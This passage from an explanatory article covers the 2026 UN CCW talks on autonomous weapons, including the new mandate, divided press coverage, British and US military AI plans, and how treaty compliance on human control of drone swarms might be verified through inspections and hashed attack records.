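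In between, delegates considered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Each change was meant to win over Russia and the United States. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The meeting ended just before 5 a.m.

Conference president Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". He said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That sounds like the two-part proposal, even though the mandate no longer included the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

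CCW decisions require consensus, so a single country can block the text that the experts draft or any later decision to adopt it as a binding protocol. Russia or the United States could take part for two years and still refuse the result in 2028. The convention's last new protocol dates from 2003.

### Did the talks collapse?

News reports on the same decision gave very different impressions. Bot Mutiny wrote that the talks had "collapsed". Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) emphasized that they had ended without a treaty mandate, and Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, said they had failed to deliver binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) led with the agreement. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by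 ABC News, made both points and quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty.

The push for a treaty mandate failed, but countries kept the talks going by adopting a new mandate and a date. The new mandate goes only slightly further than the old one. The expert group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), while its successor is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But the new wording still allows voluntary guidelines, and the experts had already agreed on the elements in September.

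Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold argues that this is now their only serious choice. An outside treaty would not need Russian or American consent and could include a clear rule for weapons that nobody can contact, but the countries that have done the most to develop autonomous weapons would not join. Which route is better may depend on whether the aim is to restrain those countries soon, which neither seems likely to do, or to set a standard that others can be pressed to adopt later.

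Leaders may also make progress outside the UN. The United States said President Trump and President Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the conference. Neither government has published an agreement from the talks.

### Armies are not waiting

The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the United States is among the military powers that have invested heavily in AI warfare, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The CCW's talks could run until 2028, so the Pentagon may be buying weapons while diplomats are still discussing which to forbid.

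Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms", RUSI notes, and a new body called Task Force RAID will look at autonomous systems, among other things. Armed forces often use "swarm" for one operator directing many drones, so Britain could keep the promise without letting any drone choose its own target.

Neither plan commits its country to standalone swarms. But purchases made now will make some future rules more expensive to accept. An army that has bought thousands of drones with a working external link can easily agree to a rule that requires one, while an army that has built its tactics around drones without a link would have to replace equipment and retrain units. Governments that want human supervision could therefore make it a condition of their own purchases before any treaty exists, for example by requiring every armed swarm to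 carry a receiver that accepts an abort order.

### Same drone, different software

Autonomy is much harder for inspectors to detect than missile silos, which they can count in satellite pictures and which take months to build. Two drones could have the same wings, camera, computer and warhead but different software, so that one waits for approval before attacking and the other doesn't. An army could switch a drone from the first kind of software to the second in minutes, even just after an inspection.

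A drone's hardware gives only limited clues about whether a person controls it. The later V2Us have no modem, but that doesn't prove they choose their own targets. Even when a drone has a working one, the software may ignore the modem.

Inspectors could read the software instead, but governments would be reluctant to show rivals how their drones recognise targets, since this could reveal how to fool the drones. The code also might not show how the drones would behave in use, because a model's behaviour depends on millions of internal numbers, and the rule requiring approval might be a single setting that an officer can switch off.

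Observers could also attend exercises, ask the army to cut the external link, and see whether the drones stop looking for new targets. This would test the behaviour that matters most for a standalone swarm. It would catch careless violations, but a government that intended to cheat could load compliant software for the day.

A treaty can be useful even with poor verification. The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used such weapons widely. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Cheating is more tempting when a weapon promises a large advantage, and generals may see a swarm that works under jamming as more useful than a blinding laser.

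### A record of every attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that armies keep records showing that a person authorised each attack. A record could include the video the operator saw, the operator's identity and the time of the decision. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body its hash, a short code computed from the record. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the hash, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the record.

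Such records would also show how carefully people were supervising. If one operator had approved 20 targets in 20 seconds, the times would suggest that nobody had examined them properly.

Inspectors could deal with the large number of attacks by checking records at random. If 1% of an army's records were false, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. They would still have to recognise that it was false, which would be difficult if the software had generated the approval itself. They could also sample only the records that the army had reported, and an army that wanted to hide an autonomous attack might not report it.

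Another problem with standalone swarms is that nobody approves their actions during the flight. The army could instead record its decisions at launch, including the targets, the area, the time limit, the software version and the officer responsible. Investigators could then tell if a drone had broken its limits, for example by striking a village outside the approved area, but they would not learn from the record why it struck a particular van inside the area.

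That would require the drone's own data, which its warhead may destroy. The drones could copy their records to one another before attacking, and a surviving drone could carry the records back. But this would add radio traffic that an enemy might detect. In many cases the enemy would recover the wreckage first. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code only because the computer was not encrypted, and a developer could easily encrypt the next one.
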